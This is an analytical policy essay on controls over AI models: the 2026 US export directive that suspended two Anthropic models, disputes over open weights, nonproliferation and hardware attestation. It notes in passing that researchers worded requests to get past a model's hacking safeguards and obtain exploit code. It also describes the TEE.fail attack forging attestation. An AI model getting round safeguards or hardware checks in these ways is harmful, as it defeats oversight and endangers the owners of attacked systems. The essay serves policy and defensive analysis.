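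Other states could still concentrate talent on a smaller scale. Malawi could probably find three engineers for an analysis unit if its president made that a priority. To staff twenty such units, it would have to take engineers from its banks, telephone companies and tax office, or pay foreigners.

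## Can controls on the models slow their spread, and what is the delay worth?

A state with engineers and chips still needs somebody to supply a model. Governments that want to slow the spread of AI can tell suppliers whom they may serve or discourage them from publishing weights. The United States did the first for eighteen days in June 2026, and its officials threatened that summer to restrict Chinese open-weight models.

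### How the United States switched off two models

On 2 June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order on AI innovation and security. It created a voluntary process for AI companies to work with the government on releasing frontier models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). It also set up a clearinghouse where government agencies handle reports of software flaws.

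A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which were built on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work.

Researchers at Amazon found a way to word requests that got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. After the government learned of their report, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter on 12 June requiring it to get a licence before any foreign person could use either model, even one who worked for Anthropic in the United States.

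Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, remained available, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*. A foreign ministry that had started using Fable 5 that week would have had to go back to an older Claude model.

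A second letter from the department, on 26 June, exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The partners were American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure. The letter exempted no one for Fable 5, so Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI also agreed to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

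The department withdrew the directive on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with an additional filter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the filter blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also increases how often harmless requests from programmers are blocked.

### Is answering a question an export?

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The department can send such a letter without first publishing a rule, so the requirement could take effect the same day.

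The letter cited two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Mayer Brown found problems with both. Export law defines "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not name that item. The rule on military intelligence applies to particular countries, but the letter covered every foreigner in the world.

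The most unusual step was to treat remote use of a model as an export. A person who asks Fable 5 a question receives text but not the model's weights. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that using software remotely was not an export if the user received no source code or technology. Even the AI Diffusion Rule had covered only the weights of certain closed models. Congress was then considering a bill on remote access, which also suggests that many legislators thought BIS did not already have the power to control it.

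The government could argue in its defence that export law might cover a model's answer if the answer contains working attack code. Mayer Brown mentions a narrow reading of the letter along these lines, in which the department was concerned about what these two models could produce and was not claiming authority over all AI models.

No court decided whether the directive was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued in Washington on 23 June (The Next Web, 2026). The company argued in its complaint that the directive exceeded the Export Control Reform Act (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026). It dropped the case after the government withdrew the directive (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, 2026).

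The BIS rule of November 2026 dealt with chips and data centres and did not settle the question either. WilmerHale notes that the rule gave BIS a new power to tell individual companies that they need a licence to send specified items to certain people or places. American policy on closed models therefore still depends largely on letters to individual companies and on voluntary agreements, which give foreign customers little basis for planning.

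### What selective access requires

The June directive shows that a government can stop the use of a hosted model very quickly. Even spyware, which depends on its vendor's updates, might keep working for a while after Israel cancelled an export licence.

Stopping only some users was much harder. To separate foreigners from Americans, a provider would have to check identity documents for millions of accounts, and companies would have to report which of their employees were foreign. The department avoided this on 26 June by approving a list of organisations. That works for a few hundred power companies and banks, but a health ministry in a poor country would probably be a low priority for any such list. Anthropic said it was working with the government to extend access to more American and international partners.

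The directive may also have denied foreigners very little. Anthropic tested weaker models and found that several, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws that Fable 5 had found. Every model it tested, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and the findings apply only to what the Amazon researchers reported, so they do not show that Kimi K2.7 could do everything Mythos 5 could.

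Anthropic has since begun drafting a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for judging how serious such a bypass is. The criteria are how far the bypass takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work remains before an attack is ready, and how easily others could find the technique. The first would also be a sensible test for export controls, because cutting off a hosted model mainly inconveniences its paying customers if a free model can already do the same thing.

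The shutdown also affected defenders. For two weeks, the Project Glasswing organisations could not use Mythos 5 to look for flaws in their own systems, while a hacker with a downloaded model could carry on.

### Where governments can still act on open weights

Nobody can send a similar letter about a model whose weights are already on thousands of hard drives. The legal scholar Joe Khawam accepts this in his article for the website Lawfare, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The main candidates are the developer before release, the companies that host the model afterwards, and the chips it runs on.

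A government has the most influence over a model before its release. It can require tests, ask the developer to leave dangerous material out of the training data, or forbid publication. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel also favour better technical safeguards, new standards and preparation by society at large. But a government can impose these requirements only on developers it has power over. British and American officials tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot published it, but had no authority to stop the release.

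Hosting is a weaker point of control. The United States could bar American websites from distributing a Chinese model and American cloud companies from running it. But Alibaba operates its own download site, ModelScope, and a state that intends to use K3 for espionage needs to download it only once. Anyone with a copy can also pass it on.

Such a ban would be a greater problem for states that rent. A poor country's education ministry that uses K3 through an American cloud company would have to find a Chinese host or buy its own servers. The ban would mostly affect ordinary users with few engineers and would have little effect on a well-staffed intelligence agency.

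Chips are the only physical item of the three, but one copy of K3 needs so few that a sanctioned state could probably get them. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that American policy is contradictory, because the United States spent three years building controls on chips and then exempted published weights from its most comprehensive rule.

### The dispute in Washington over Chinese models

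K3's release in July 2026 made this contradiction a political issue. Some administration officials suggested they would soon restrict Chinese open models in retaliation for the alleged distillation of American ones, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". Lawfare reported another idea, which was to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

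Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations answered with the joint letter against broad restrictions. Many signatories had commercial reasons to sign. Microsoft, for example, rents out computers that run free models. Their argument could still be right, but the number of signatories is weak evidence of how safe open weights are.

Dean Ball made the best-known case against open weights. He is a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, one of the companies that signed the letter. According to the International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds*, he called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", arguing that they discourage investment in the frontier, and predicted that a world dominated by them would end with the state providing AI as public infrastructure.

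The same essay, which also appeared on the website Truth on the Market, replied that free substitutes are no threat as long as customers keep paying for something better, and that if customers switch, the better model was not worth its price to them. It argued that Ball cannot claim both that frontier models are valuable and that free models will remove the incentive to build them.

But both could be true. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on a model, and an equally good free one appears four months later. Customers may value the original highly during those months and still pay too little to cover its cost. Checking whether this is happening would require company accounts, though the fast growth in Anthropic's spending suggests that investors are not yet discouraged. The answer matters to technologically weak states because free models that rely partly on distillation will improve more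 slowly if fewer companies build strong models to copy.

Tech Policy Press took a position between the two camps. It agreed that banning open models was "a terrible idea", but argued that their developers, like those of closed models, should have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level. An article on Just Security, a website on law and national security, similarly preferred decisions on individual models. It warned that export controls on open models would force developers to identify every user, which would end open access and do little about domestic misuse.

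These proposals would be fairly easy to apply to Meta or Nvidia but much harder to Moonshot, whose managers may care more about what the Chinese Commerce Ministry wants than about an American duty of care.

### The case for nonproliferation

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made the most ambitious case for restriction in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They wanted controls like those on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to keep AI capabilities that could be used as weapons away from "rogue actors", especially terrorists.

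They proposed three kinds of protection. Governments would track advanced chips roughly as they track enriched uranium, and some chips could have features that reveal their location or stop them from working in the wrong place. Developers would guard their models' weights against theft and would not publish the most dangerous ones. Hosted models would have safeguards against harmful requests, with exceptions for users with a proven need.

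The best argument for this approach is that a catastrophe would do far more harm than ordinary misuse. If a model could help a small group start a pandemic, a few years' delay would be worth a great deal even if the restrictions eventually failed. Imperfect controls can also work for a long time, as nuclear controls did in Libya.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, replied in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that the resources needed for any given AI capability fall quickly, so a policy of denying that capability must cover more and more people and computers. The cost of enriching uranium has not fallen nearly as fast.

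As a rough calculation, suppose a dangerous capability now takes 10²⁶ operations to train, and this requirement falls sixfold a year, the central estimate by Ho and colleagues. The costs below assume H100 chips that run at 40% of their maximum speed and rent for $2 an hour.

| Years from now | Operations needed | Cost of the final training run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | $140 million |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | $23 million |
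| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | $4 million |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | $650,000 |

Inspectors would have to watch a few dozen companies at the start, but three years later they would have to watch universities, start-ups and anyone who could borrow $650,000. A new developer would also need a competent team, and the actual rate could be much slower or faster. But a government would have to lower its threshold nearly every year, and each reduction would bring more harmless projects under supervision.

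Supporters of nonproliferation can answer that they want to restrict a few capabilities, not all strong models, and that controls are useful while they last. This answer is reasonable for weapons science but less convincing for programming and hacking, because finding flaws in an enemy's software takes the same skill as finding them in a company's own product.

### Using the delay to prepare

Toner proposed treating the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability as an "adaptation buffer". The first company to build a capable model gives everyone else early warning of what cheap models will soon be able to do. Governments and companies should use that time to make the capability less harmful, for example by fixing software or improving checks on orders of synthetic DNA.

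Pilz, Heim and Brown reached a similar conclusion in 2023 from their model of training costs. They argued that the developers with the most compute will usually discover a new capability first, so those developers should test for dangers and share what they learn. Governments should then build defences before the access effect brings the same capability within reach of many others. They did not rule out restricting the spread of especially dangerous capabilities.

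In this view, a control that works for only six months can still be useful, depending on what defenders do in that time. Toner's argument is also a reason for developers to offer a new model to defenders before everyone else, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing.

Technologically weak states get the same delay as everyone else, but they can't make full use of it because they have too few people to prepare. A large American bank can assign fifty engineers to a new threat, while a ministry with two system administrators may not hear about the threat in time, or may be unable to act if it does.

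### Who supplies the states that are turned away?

Another objection to restriction is that it moves the risk elsewhere. Most of the world's computing power is in a few countries, so open weights are one of the few ways a poor state can run AI under its own control. If American companies stop offering them, that state will go to another supplier or to unofficial copies, and nobody will supervise how it uses the models.

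Another Just Security article makes the diplomatic version of this argument. Most governments and universities will never be able to build a frontier model, and many cannot afford to depend on closed ones, so they will build on open models. Shutting down American open models would lead them to use Chinese ones. Tech Policy Press' *AI Export Controls Need a Touchup, Not an Overhaul* adds that broad controls could leave officials knowing less about where models are going and lead allies and neutral countries to develop alternatives.

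Earlier experience supports the prediction about suppliers. American restraint on drone sales helped China and Turkey win the market, and Z.ai advertised GLM-5.2 as a model without borders one day after the June directive. A Lawfare commentary also argued that the United States cannot stay ahead by denying rivals its best models.

The claim about supervision is weaker. An American open-weight model running on a ministry's own server is as unsupervised as a Chinese one. If the ministry rents a Chinese model from its developer, the developer can monitor how the ministry uses it, although it may not tell the United States. American companies certainly lose customers and influence when Chinese models displace theirs, but this makes the world less safe only if the Chinese model has worse safeguards or the state would otherwise have used a closely monitored service. GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive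 biological questions than American models did, which is some evidence of worse safeguards.

#### Safeguards in the chips

Some critics of restriction propose building supervision into the hardware, so that states could have capable models without anyone giving up all control. This relies on attestation, in which a chip uses a secret key to sign a statement about the software it is running. Someone elsewhere can check the signature before trusting the machine.

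For example, a developer could send a ministry encrypted weights. The ministry's chips would receive the decryption key only after proving that they were running an approved version of the software with its safeguards in place. The model would then run in a protected area of the chip that even the machine's owner could not read. The developer would keep its weights secret, and the ministry would not have to send its documents abroad.

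Parts of this already exist. Nvidia's H100 supports confidential computing, which encrypts data while the chip uses it. A more ambitious design called FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees) would put a secure processor next to the AI chip, inside an enclosure that reveals or resists tampering. The processor could enforce rules on how people use the chip, including rules that several governments agree on.

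The weak point is that the ministry physically possesses the machine. In October 2025 academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from the protected areas of recent Intel and AMD processors. They could then forge proof that a computer was running Nvidia's confidential computing. The attack requires access to the server and some skill with electronics, which would stop most ministries but not a determined intelligence agency.

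Millions of existing chips have no such controls, and no one can add safeguards to K3's weights now that they are public. A poor state might also refuse hardware that a foreign government could disable, especially after what happened to Fable 5 users. The idea is more promising as an additional offer for future closed models. A ministry that mainly wants privacy could accept it, while one that fears sanctions would still prefer a free download.

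### From Mythos Preview to a laptop

The value of a delay is easier to judge for a single capability. AISI's simulated company network is a good example because the same test covers both closed and open models. The table starts in April 2026, when AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the 32-step attack.

The later dates are projections. If open-weight models trail by six or seven months on cyber tasks, one as reliable as Mythos Preview would have appeared in October or November 2026, though AISI had not published such a result by late November. Epoch AI estimates that frontier performance reaches a single consumer chip within a year, which would put a model of that level on one by April 2027. A slower estimate is based on gpt-oss-120b, which matches a closed model from January 2025 and fits on laptops that were due in autumn 2026, about twenty months later.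 The same delay would put a model as capable as Mythos Preview on a laptop in December 2027.

To estimate how much defenders could do in each period, one can use patching as a guide. Verizon, an American telecommunications company, reported in its *Data Breach Investigations Report* (2024) that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the serious flaws that hackers were known to be exploiting, counting from the day a patch became available. After a year, about 8% were still open. If the share falls at a steady rate between those two points, the percentage still open after *t* days is:

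50 × e^(−0.0059 × (*t* − 55))

The table assumes software makers had patches ready on the first day, which is generous to defenders. The last column is a judgement about what a small government security team could do.

| Time since April 2026 | Who could use the capability | Flaws still open | What a small team could finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | Organisations that Anthropic selected | 100% | Nothing yet |
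| 3–4 months | Anyone with Kimi K3 and enough chips, at about one success in ten | 36% | List machines exposed to the internet, require a second login step, make offline back-ups |
| 6–7 months | Users of an open model as reliable as Mythos Preview | 20% | Install most patches, practise restoring a system |
| 12 months | Owners of one good consumer chip, on the faster estimate | 8% | Replace the worst unsupported machines, if the budget allows |
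| 20 months | Laptop owners, on the slower estimate | No figure | Replace one large system, train some new staff |

The second and third rows matter most for a state that wants to attack others, because it can afford a server with sixteen chips. The later rows matter more for criminals and armed groups. Even then, a laptop would be slow. One of AISI's attempts can use 100 million tokens, and writing that many at 30 tokens a second would take more than five weeks. The real time would be shorter, since much of that total is probably text the model reads, and reading is faster than writing.

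By this formula, the first few months of additional delay are also worth much more than later ones. If a control had postponed K3's publication by three months, from about day 110 to day 200, the share of flaws still open to attackers with the new model would have fallen from 36% to 21%. Another three months would have cut that share by about 9 more percentage points, and three months after that by about 5.

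Verizon's figures come from organisations that at least scan their networks for flaws. Many ministries in poor countries run software whose makers no longer issue patches. If a third of a ministry's machines ran such software, the same three-month delay would reduce the share of its flaws still open only from 57% to 47%, and no delay, however long, could bring it below 33%. Such a ministry would gain more from a grant for new computers than from a ban on K3.

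### Capabilities that favour attack

Hacking tools help defenders too, so it matters who gets them first. Suppose an attacker finds a share *a* of the flaws in a program, and the defender independently finds and fixes a share *d*. The share the attacker can use is:

*a* × (1 − *d*)

If an attacker and a defender search for flaws independently, the attacker can use only those the defender misses. When both have weak tools and each finds 10% of the flaws, the attacker can use 9% of them. When each finds 50%, the attacker can use 25%. When both have excellent tools and each finds 90%, the share falls back to 9%. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe's *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019) describes this pattern, in which growing investment on both sides can help attackers at first and defenders later.

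Unequal access makes a large difference. If the attacker finds 90% of the flaws and the defender finds 30%, the attacker can use 63% of them. Giving defenders the better tool a few months early could therefore prevent much of the damage. If a software company finds 90% of the flaws but a ministry installs only half the patches, *d* is 45% and the same attacker can still use almost half the flaws. These numbers are illustrative, and two sides with the same model would probably find many of the same flaws, which would help the defender.

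People can't be protected from a new pathogen as quickly as software can be patched. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain approved the first fully tested vaccine that December, nearly eleven months later. By the end of 2021, fewer than one person in ten in low-income countries had received a dose. An international initiative now aims to have vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. Even if it succeeds, production and delivery will take longer, and poor countries may again have to wait.

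For such a threat, a four-month lag would not give defenders enough time. A delay would still have value even if nobody prepared. If publishing a model added a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year, postponing publication by six months would avoid about half a percentage point of risk. That may far outweigh the benefits users lose by waiting. The argument for stopping publication altogether is strongest for this kind of threat, but it depends on whether the model adds that much risk. So far the evidence for a large effect on people without laboratory skills is weak, and no one can calculate the 1% from it.

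Restrictions can also interfere with defence. In *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) argued that rules meant to stop the spread of biological weapons may be increasing the danger. This is especially worrying for poor countries, where an outbreak may start and doctors need good information quickly. A rule that blocked a model's help with a few laboratory methods would harm these countries much less than one that denied them the whole model.

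Controls on models can't delay some uses that favour attack. A drone that steers itself for its last few seconds, for example, needs only a tiny model that civilian researchers published years ago. In surveillance, when a government uses a downloaded model to search its citizens' calls, the citizens need to adapt, and Toner's buffer helps them only if someone warns them to move to encrypted apps.

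Where a capability clearly favours attack and a general-purpose model would supply it, the time to act is before the developer publishes the weights. A handful of Chinese companies and the ministries that regulate them decided whether to publish the weights of the best open models of 2026. The United States could test those models, complain about them or make them harder to host, but it could not keep their weights private without China's cooperation.
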